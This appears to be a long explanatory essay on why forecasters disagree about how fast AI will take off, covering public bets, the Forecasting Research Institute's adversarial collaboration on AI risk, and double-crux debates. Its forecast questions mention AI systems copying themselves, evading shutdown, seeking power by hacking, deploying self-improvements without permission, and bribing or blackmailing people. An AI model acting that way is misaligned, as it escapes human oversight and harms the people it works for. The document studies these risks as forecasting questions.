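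Cotra identified a more direct disagreement, over how long successive AIs would take to become superintelligent if they had to improve themselves without people. Christiano expects this time to start out very long and fall steadily, perhaps by half each year. Yudkowsky expects most AIs never to become superintelligent this way, until one appears that can do it quickly. Both agreed that an AI able to do it in two hours would come after one that needed two years, but they disagreed about whether it would arrive more than two years later. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years at one a year, though Christiano expected AI to speed up progress along the way.

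Christiano later turned this into a forecast for 2026. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that developers, using only larger models and known techniques, would build an AI that was clearly improving itself, but as slowly as "a dumb kid" would. He put the chance much higher if somebody made a serious effort. He thought Yudkowsky would consider such an AI unlikely without a new discovery. This is probably the most relevant prediction in the exchange, but it is hard to judge. In early 2026, AI agents could improve the training of small models by themselves for a while before getting stuck. Christiano could call that slow self-improvement, and Yudkowsky could say he had predicted they would get stuck.

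### One bit on a gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question to bet on. They asked whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, looked up old problems and medal cutoffs and put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky spent less time on it and put the chance at at least 16 per cent. They published the forecasts in early 2022, and Christiano treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16 per cent.

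Christiano and Yudkowsky bet no money. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he won. One bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so if an AI won one, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84, a ratio of 1.1.

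This is weak evidence. Someone who started out thinking each man equally likely to be right would move to 67 per cent for Yudkowsky after a gold medal, or to 52 per cent for Christiano without one. Yudkowsky would need five independent wins of this size in a row to pass 95 per cent. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so observers could reasonably not change their minds much either way.

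He also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. Both changes are about what you would expect from evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as it would be if the hypothesis were false.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Some LessWrong readers weren't sure that the announcements met the exact terms of the bet, but they considered the result a win or very nearly a win for Yudkowsky.

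Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about AI's progress, because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates each problem's difficulty on a scale where the hardest get 50. In 2025, five of the problems scored 25 or less, which had happened only one other time since 2000. The sixth scored 50, and neither model solved it. In May, Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, so solving the five easier ones didn't require a new ability. Failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did think the models had become more reliable, since they wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt at each.

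Epoch AI was asking what the contest added to what people knew in the spring of 2025. The bet was about what people expected in 2022, when an AI that could solve five olympiad problems of any kind would have surprised Christiano. Luck still matters, because an AI would get four attempts and, as Christiano had pointed out, one of the four contests might happen to be easy for machines. He was more confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problem, and gave it less than a 4 per cent chance of success under the same conditions. Neither model solved it in 2025. Google's AlphaProof had solved a hard problem in 2024, but not within the time limits.

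The bigger weakness is that a gold medal is weak evidence about takeoff, because someone could expect rapid progress in mathematics without expecting AI to leap ahead suddenly. When Christiano and Yudkowsky published their forecasts, one reader took Yudkowsky's side "for different reasons", and another thought most people in deep learning would put the chance above 16 per cent. AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024, and a year later two companies' models solved five in the same month. Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but these results look more like the steady, competitive progress that Christiano expects.

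### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong claimed that AI had a more than 30 per cent chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by listing seven milestones and offering to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. They offered even odds on a bet ending in January 2026. On a bet ending in January 2030, they would risk $1 for every $3 from the other side.

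Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on 2030. The table gives the milestones and what Barnett thought of them less than a year later.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run that uses over 10³⁰ operations or would cost $1 billion | Likely by 2026 if computing power kept doubling every six months |
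| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that reliably loads and empties a dishwasher at close to human speed | Probably still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles | Easier than he had realised |

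Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Neither had formally lost yet, but Barnett thought he clearly would, and he didn't want to win on a technicality. He was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about almost every milestone. For example, he had thought MATH was difficult partly because the best previous score was only 6.9 per cent. When he looked more closely, he found that the score came from a version of GPT-2 and that many of the problems were simple.

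The structure of the bet also worked against Barnett and Besiroglu. If each of the seven milestones had only a 30 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of AI reaching at least two would be 67 per cent. If AI had to reach all of them or none, that chance would be 30 per cent. The true chance is probably between the two, so Barnett and Besiroglu could have been right to think each milestone unlikely and still have made a bad bet.

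Barnett said he chose benchmarks because they were "fairly neutral markers between takeoff views". People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will do well on tests before it becomes generally intelligent, even if it has almost no effect on the economy until then. Barnett expected a long delay between good test scores and large economic effects. Using benchmarks made the bet acceptable to both sides, but it also meant that losing wouldn't show that his view of takeoff was wrong.

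By his own account, losing moved his median date for AI that does very well in college exams from around 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047. The gap between the two shrank from about 40 years to 22. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he still thought AI could become general and dangerous well before it could push world growth above 30 per cent a year.

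### Fifteen per cent growth by 2033

A bet made on the social network X in August 2026 is about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it, and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records what they and three others agreed. MacAskill has bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

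MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person in the United States is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached in any quarter up to a year earlier. Growth that only makes up for a recession does not count. If output per person falls from 100 to 90 and then rises by 15 per cent, it reaches 103.5, only 3.5 per cent above the earlier peak. Steady growth of 10 per cent a year would also be too slow to meet the condition, although it would double output per person in just over seven years.

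The terms count only human beings as people, so a government couldn't lower the figure for output per person by adding AI systems to the population. If growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties will wait for the official third estimate. They have adjusted the stakes for inflation but put no money aside, so each is trusting the others to pay.

At 4 to 1, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of explosive growth is 20 per cent. The bettors' own estimates may differ from this, because a dollar may be worth less to people who have just become much richer. Someone who would value it half as much after explosive growth should take MacAskill's side only if they think the chance is at least a third, and might take Moll's side even if they think it is somewhat above 20 per cent. MacAskill has partly avoided this problem by arranging for Moll to give any winnings to a charity working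 on AI safety or similar risks.

If growth reaches 15 per cent, that will be strong evidence against the view that AI's effects take decades. It would also count against Yudkowsky's expectation that the economy will look normal until the end. If growth stays low, we will learn much less about takeoff, because a win for Moll and Ho would fit several different views. Peter, who expects a slow takeoff, should bet on Moll's side, and so should Maria, who expects a fast one but not until 2060. Yudkowsky's main scenario also has no quarter of 15 per cent growth before the world ends.

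### Why there are so few bets

People who expect catastrophe have little reason to accept a bet that pays them afterwards. In their bet, the economist Bryan Caplan therefore paid Yudkowsky up front. As a reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer explained, Yudkowsky will pay Caplan if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030. This works like a loan. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe should be willing to take $1,000 now and repay up to $2,000 if the world survives, ignoring interest. But a bank might lend to them more cheaply, and the sceptic has to trust them not to spend everything before then.

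Long bets also tie up money. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on a $1,500 stake over nearly eight years, a return of less than 4 per cent a year if he won. One critic said he would do better with an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts instead, which would have reduced this problem.

It is also hard to find odds that both sides should disagree about. The post that provoked their offer gave dangerous AI a chance of just over 30 per cent. To accept the bet on 2030, the post's author needed to put the chance of two or more milestones being met at 75 per cent or higher. The milestones were easier than dangerous AI, but readers disagreed about how much easier, and several said they could believe the post and still turn down the bet. Barnett thought he would probably lose the bet on 2030 but accepted it because the odds were good.

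Another problem is that most people forecast the next few years by extending current trends, whatever they think will happen later. This also came up in 2025 when the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams met. If two people's forecasts diverge only a few months before takeoff, a bet between them may not pay out in time to be useful. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet that put a 25 per cent chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045, provided that automation caused it. Christiano found this unsatisfying because, unless they waited until 2045, Yudkowsky could win only once the end was so close that there was no time left for four such years.

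Precise terms can also turn an argument about whether AI is about to become dangerous into one about the wording of a bet. This happened in March 2023, when the British government announced plans for a £900 million supercomputer and a reader asked whether it would meet Barnett and Besiroglu's billion-dollar condition. It wouldn't, because the condition concerned the cost of training one model, not of building the machine. Barnett replied that he was thinking of paying early because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory.

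Betting on the order of events would avoid some of these problems. In 2021 Christiano said that by the time AI takes over from people in improving AI, the industries that design and make computer hardware and software would probably account for 10 to 20 per cent of the world economy. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI's effect on the economy small until it could bypass them. They could bet on whether those industries' share will be above or below 5 per cent when AI takes over, without agreeing on when that will happen. They would still need to agree on how to recognise that point, and Yudkowsky might have only a few days to collect his winnings if he is right about what happens next.

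## An adversarial collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent weeks looking for questions to bet on and found one. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for a similar eight-week project. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that people who disagree design together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

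The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. We can learn little from the headline results about participants' views on takeoff, because someone can expect a fast takeoff but little risk if they think AI will be easy to control, or a slow takeoff and a great deal of risk. But participants also answered some questions about pace, and their answers to these were very far apart.

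### Eight weeks and little movement

The 11 skeptics had each given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

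Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put existential risk if it happened.

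By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of existential risk had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. That change came that spring, after the release of GPT-4, and was unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

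Estimates varied widely around each group's median. The skeptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 2 per cent, and the concerned group's from 2.4 to 55 per cent. The highest estimate among the skeptics was 20,000 times their lowest, and close to the lowest in the concerned group.

### How to score a crux

A useful crux must be reasonably likely to happen and must change somebody's mind. The study's first metric, *value of information*, combines the two. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts existential risk at 25 per cent. An event with a 20 per cent chance would lower this estimate to 6.2 per cent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates must average 25 per cent, because someone who expects to become less worried on average should be less worried already.

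If an estimate moves from *q* to *p*, the metric gives the size of the change as

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The value of information is the average of D over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With natural logarithms, D is 0.123 for the fall to 6.2 per cent and 0.006 for the rise to 29.7 per cent, so the average is about 0.029. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.562, so the crux is about 5 per cent as informative as knowing the answer. At least half the concerned participants had a crux this informative, and at least half the skeptics had one that was 9.5 per cent as informative as knowing the answer.

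*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. For example, a skeptic with the pseudonym Blake put existential risk at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. The crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild".

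| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Existential risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Existential risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The metric uses a 22 per cent chance of a yes, a compromise between their two forecasts. On its logarithmic scale, resolving the crux would close 5.35 per cent of the gap on average. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 percentage points, though averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 1.0.

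This was the best shared crux in the study, and the most effective one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. A yes would leave Blake and Yael further apart. The expected agreement comes from the more likely outcome, in which 2030 ends without such a finding and Yael becomes less worried. The gap between them would shrink on average only if a yes is less likely than Yael thinks.

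### Whether the groups understood each other

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. Critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments. In a survey at the end of the new study, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists were similar. For instance, both wrote that the best skeptical arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical.

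Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement in one part of their report and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because the concerned group spent less than half as long on the project as the skeptics, and only the skeptics had a special reading list and question sessions with experts on AI risk. The study was therefore a better test of whether the concerned group's case would persuade skeptics than of the reverse. People can also summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

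### What would change their minds by 2030

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. The table gives each group's median answers to the questions most relevant to takeoff, with the concerned group first. Each median was calculated separately, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and may not be exactly consistent.

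| Event | Chance of a yes | Existential risk after a yes | Existential risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI writes software that is better at writing AI, without being asked, and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 21% / 0.10% |
| By 2030, the compute needed for the best result on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 23% / 0.10% |
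| The American economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |
| By 2070, world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 20% / 0.10% |

The groups disagreed most about explosive growth. Concerned participants' estimates of its probability ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, and skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.1 to 11.2 per cent.

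Yet even if both groups knew that explosive growth was coming, they would still disagree about existential risk, with median estimates of 26 per cent among the concerned and 0.5 per cent among the skeptics. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that companies could produce such growth only if they had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought that AI capable of producing it could also be dangerous.

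Rosenberg and colleagues found that short-term expectations explained little of the disagreement. This conclusion has two limits. First, a person who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it at 1 per cent or higher, so the skeptics could never have predicted large changes in their own views. Second, the researchers asked about each crux separately, and the result for the best one doesn't show how much all the events of seven years could narrow the gap together. Ten independent cruxes that each closed 5 per cent of the remaining gap would close 40 per cent of the original gap, though the real cruxes overlap and would probably close less.

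Each group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was about the views of people like themselves. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, when surveyed again in 2030, would give AI at least a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. If so, the median skeptic would put existential risk at 1 per cent. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, including Christiano, would say that their estimates had halved. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 per cent. The same result would not change the median skeptic's estimate, which made this the question most likely to widen the gap between the groups, by about 10 per cent on average.

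Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated their peers' opinions as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, rather than planning to copy them. But we can't tell from these questions what that evidence would be. If a skeptic would worry more once other superforecasters did, we still need to know what would worry the others.

### From powerful AI to AI in charge

The third explanation, and the one most relevant to takeoff, was that the groups expected different things in the longer term. The researchers defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic put the chance that it would exist by 2100 at 90 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. But when the researchers asked when AI would displace people as the main force that determines the future,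 the median answer was 2450 among the skeptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

Taken at face value, the skeptics' medians imply a gap of at least 350 years between powerful AI and AI's dominance. The concerned group's date for dominance is only 22 years after the study, so powerful AI would have to both arrive and become dominant by then. The two groups agreed almost perfectly about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100.

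The skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay:

- AI may do 95 per cent of cognitive work and still need people for an important remainder, as happened with self-driving cars.
- Robots may take much longer to develop than AI that can reason, and AI would need them to control physical resources.
- AI may run out of useful data, especially if it learns mainly from text.
- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20 per cent chance by 2100, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

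Concerned participants cited the feedback loop in AI research and also pointed out that AI could affect the physical world without robots, by acting through computer systems or by bribing or blackmailing people.

The researchers also asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The groups' overall estimates were fairly close, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the skeptics, but they again expected the danger at different times.

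| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |

However, the 405-year gap between the groups' dates for AI's dominance reflects more than their views on takeoff. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether AI would count as dominant if people chose to follow its advice because it served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into machines. The question also combines what AI can do with who controls it. Two people could agree completely about takeoff and both expect superintelligence in 2050, but if one thinks people will always control it, she should answer "never", while the other might answer 2051. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", and some expected AI to remain a tool or stay under human control.

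Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they still don't know when the skeptics expect superintelligence. The same reader suggested asking when AI will be as far ahead of present-day people as people are ahead of field mice. If the institute asked for both that date and a date for powerful AI, the time between them would be a fairly direct forecast of how long takeoff lasts.

The forecasts of explosive growth are some evidence that the groups really disagree about pace. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so fear of a takeover should have lowered the concerned group's forecast, but it was still more than twenty times the skeptics' forecast. Different timelines could explain part of this difference, since some skeptics may not expect powerful AI until after 2070.

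### Worldviews and other explanations

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. As in the 2022 tournament, skeptics tended to expect slow change and distrusted theories about the distant future. Concerned participants were more willing to trust arguments with several steps, and often started from the example of species that died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much smarter.

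A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi pointed out that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for people to die out, while the concerned group lists the things that must go right for them to survive. If a skeptic lists five things that must go wrong and gives each a 25 per cent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. If a concerned forecaster lists five things that must go right and gives each a 95 per cent chance, the chance that at least one fails is 23 per cent. The choice of list matters far more than small changes to the individual estimates, none of which looks extreme. The figures in this example are invented, but the results come close to the two groups' medians.

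Still, that the groups barely converged is only weak evidence that differing worldviews explain their disagreement. The participants spent eight weeks discussing arguments, many of which they already knew, and learned little about AI itself. Two people who disagreed only about how quickly robots will improve might also have kept their opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues settled on worldview partly because the other explanations had failed to account for the gap. They suggest testing whether the same people also disagree about long theoretical arguments on other subjects, which would provide better evidence.

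How the institute recruited participants makes this harder to resolve. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group came largely through the funder's network, so the groups differed in training and social circle as well as in their assumptions. The researchers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the medians for these 22 people would be a poor guide to what superforecasters or AI researchers think in general.

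With only 11 people in each group, many of the crux rankings could be due to chance. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the participants, with some people appearing more than once. The concerned group's top cruxes stayed near the top, but most of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

A more basic problem is that both metrics rely on people to predict how they would react to events. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two increasingly deadly or costly AI disasters, their median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37 per cent. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17 per cent, so they now saw the disasters as a reason for less concern rather than more. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them became less worried during the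 study because of growing attention from governments.

### The 2030 questions at the end of 2026

These questions can't be answered no until their deadlines, which at the end of 2026 are still three or four years away. This matters most for the question about METR, because a no is what would bring the groups closer together. A yes could come sooner, but only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities, in the real world or in a close simulation of it. An AI that broke out of one test environment, or into one company's computers, would not be enough.

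Another question would take less to answer, because a single incident could settle it. The question is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI for seeking power, if the AI cost at least $10 million. The concerned group gave this a 30 per cent chance and the skeptics 5 per cent. Hacking, taking over computing resources or opening a bank account would count as seeking power if the AI did it on its own initiative. People might still argue about whether pausing a model counts as disabling it.

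The questions about self-improvement require much more than the progress described earlier. Anthropic's AI does a growing share of the company's research at the company's request, but the study's question requires AI to act without being asked and to deploy the result without permission. If software efficiency triples every year, a 100-fold improvement takes a little over four years. Achieving it in one month would require progress about 50 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

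Nobody can yet answer the question that the skeptics found most informative, because it depends on what the superforecasters say when the institute surveys them again in 2030.

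## Structured debates and double-crux conversations

Everyone in the 2023 study got the same prepared questions. In a conversation, two people can instead follow up on their own disagreements as they emerge, and the double-crux method is a procedure for doing that. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught it at workshops on reasoning.

### How the method works

Suppose Alice thinks schools should have uniforms and Bob thinks they shouldn't. They first agree on what their words mean and make the question as specific as they can. Each separately lists beliefs that would change their mind if they turned out to be false, and then they compare lists. Alice might support uniforms because she thinks they reduce bullying, while Bob opposes them because he thinks they don't. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about bullying, they have a double crux. Each then imagines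 learning the answer and checks whether they would hesitate to switch. If the new question is still too vague to investigate, they repeat the process until they reach something they can look up or test.

Double-crux conversations can succeed without settling the question. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, counts it as a win when both people accept the same if-then statements. In a disagreement about school uniforms, for example, both would agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't otherwise.

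According to CFAR, both people have to accept they might be wrong, assume the other is arguing in good faith, believe the question has a true answer, and be curious about it. It also helps if both have agreed to use the method, because someone who already feels attacked may suspect a trap when asked for their underlying reasons. Some people have no single crux. If someone has eight reasons for a view and any five would be enough, CFAR advises saying so and carrying on in whatever way seems best.

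Sabien calls the method tentative and says it "has yet to receive formal study". Published examples are the best evidence on how well this kind of conversation works for disagreements about takeoff, although their participants didn't follow CFAR's steps exactly.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021

Yudkowsky also talked to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021, the same month he looked for bets with Christiano. They argued by text in a chat channel while Nate Soares moderated. Ngo and Soares wrote running summaries, which appear with the transcripts.

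The conversation most closely related to takeoff, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, began with Ngo's claim that Yudkowsky was making related mistakes about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, and *consequentialism*, which here means choosing actions by working out which will bring about a desired outcome. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky thought these abstractions applied usefully to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. This disagreement is hard to turn into a crux because no single observation shows whether an abstraction is good enough.

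The difference between chimpanzees and people was more promising. Ngo argued in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that evolution selects much more strongly for using intelligence to develop technology once there is a culture to build on. Chimpanzees evolved without such a culture, but AI learns from human culture from the start, so later systems shouldn't gain much from this source. Yudkowsky, however, thought it would be a mistake to explain his own model of the difference directly, and in a later conversation between the two, Ngo had to ask how they should proceed instead.

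In that conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3's abilities were evidence for Christiano's view over his own. Yudkowsky conceded that they were some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky adopted the other's position.

### Three hours on timelines

*AI Timelines* was more successful at finding cruxes. In 2023 Oliver Habryka asked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil to spend three hours writing to one another about when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their median forecasts were 13, 4 and 40 years, respectively. Much of the discussion was about how soon AI could speed up its own development.

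Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from models like Davidson's, which forecast AI from computing power. They disagreed about whether AI could do these jobs while companies could still expand training just by spending more on available chips. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not, while Cotra put the chance at about 25 per cent. Erdil thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that a model like Davidson's captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure it did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra.

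The best candidate for a shared crux was *transfer learning*, the ability to use learning from one area to learn quickly in another. Erdil said he would move substantially towards shorter timelines if an AI trained only on platform games and puzzle adventures became decent at a shooting game after an hour. The same result would have moved Cotra's timelines close to Kokotajlo's. But it wasn't a crux for Kokotajlo, who thought AI could transform AI research without this ability.

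Kokotajlo also wrote a six-stage scenario and asked how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each stage. The table gives the answers for the first five stages, and superintelligence arrives in the sixth.

| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. It becomes an assistant that people leave working by itself | 65% | 37% | 12% |
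| 3. A larger model plays some unfamiliar games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. AI reportedly doubles researchers' productivity at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the AI research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The first four stages would widen the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil from 44 percentage points to 60, even though the forecasters would treat the evidence as similarly strong. Kokotajlo's odds would rise ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1, Erdil's nearly sevenfold and Cotra's twelvefold. Most of the remaining disagreement would come from how likely they had thought AGI was at the start.

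### Explosive growth

The same year, Besiroglu debated the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection?*. They wrote the debate over a few months in a shared document, Clancy says in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*. They asked what would happen once AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, or roughly 20 per cent a year, for at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65 per cent and Clancy at 10 to 20 per cent.

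Clancy pointed out that machines had been taking over tasks for a century without speeding up growth. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines did one small part of a job, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. They agreed that growth would probably explode only if automation became much faster or reached every task. The debate was a success by Sabien's standard, because they had found a question that mattered to both and roughly agreed on what each answer would imply.

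Clancy and Besiroglu still couldn't answer the question. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as scarce materials, slow clinical trials, professional licences and audiences who want human performers. Besiroglu suggested ways around several of these, such as launching many rocket designs at once instead of waiting to learn from each failure. Clancy found such answers speculative. He also distrusted economic models as guides to conditions far outside past experience, and said his doubts about reasoning without data made him question how much a more intelligent machine could achieve.

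Besiroglu concluded that a probability between 25 and 75 per cent was reasonable, which was softer than his opening statement, though the range still included his 65 per cent. Clancy still expected AI to raise growth without making it explosive. He proposed that they meet again when output per person had tripled, which would take about six years at 20 per cent growth and 55 years at 2 per cent.

### A speed limit on AI

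In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about how well skills transfer from simulations to the world, and about whether dangers would first appear in milder forms. Narayanan argued that AI has to learn much of what it needs by doing real work inside organisations, which limits how quickly it can improve. Cotra worried that companies might train AI mostly on games, code and their own internal work, and use it mainly to speed up AI research. Outsiders would then have little warning when the companies applied it elsewhere.

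Narayanan said he would change his mind if an AI learned a practical skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory. A general assistant good enough for him to use by 2025 or 2026 would also change his mind. Cotra asked him to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that they let AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views.

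Cotra asked most of the questions, so we learn much less about what would change her mind. Neither announced a new forecast, but both wanted AI companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

### Why people rarely converge

Disagreements often have no single crux. Cotra told Kokotajlo that it was hard to argue about whether a scenario had a 25 or a 50 per cent chance, because so little evidence separates the two. Suppose five independent facts are each 1.25 times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. Together they raise a 25 per cent chance to 50, but refuting one lowers it only to 45. Similarly, Clancy said that none of his bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth alone and that their accumulation was what mattered. Besiroglu could therefore win arguments about several of them without changing Clancy's view much. Erdil's doubt was even harder to address, because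 he thought the compute-based models were plausibly missing something important, even though any particular thing he could name was unlikely to be it.

This explanation fits the conversations best. Others have some support, but each accounts for less.

Some cruxes can't be settled yet because they concern future events, such as economic growth after AI can do everything. Researchers could already test transfer learning, but they were held back partly by secrecy about training data. To show that an AI has learned something new, they need to know what it was trained on. Cotra had also looked for a good test without finding one.

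People also use the same words differently. Erdil's jump from 30 to 95 per cent at stage 5, which looked like a crux, depended on his assumption that the AI could run nearly the whole company. When Cotra and Kokotajlo questioned him, he said he might hardly raise his estimate at all if the AI could only do the research. CFAR says disagreements often dissolve once people remove an ambiguity, but in this case the ambiguity had hidden a disagreement. In the other discussion, Narayanan and Cotra could both be right because, as Cotra observed, he was asking when AI would reach the last job and she was asking where it would first have explosive effects.

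The two may also have had different ideas about how to argue. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, a LessWrong post, found their discussion surprisingly hard to summarise, partly because Narayanan tied his claims to their context. When Cotra asked whether he would support a pause if an experiment showed that AI could help school pupils make smallpox, he first said that earlier tests should give warning and that other measures would work better. When she pressed him, he accepted that some kind of pause might be justified, provided freely available models weren't just as capable.

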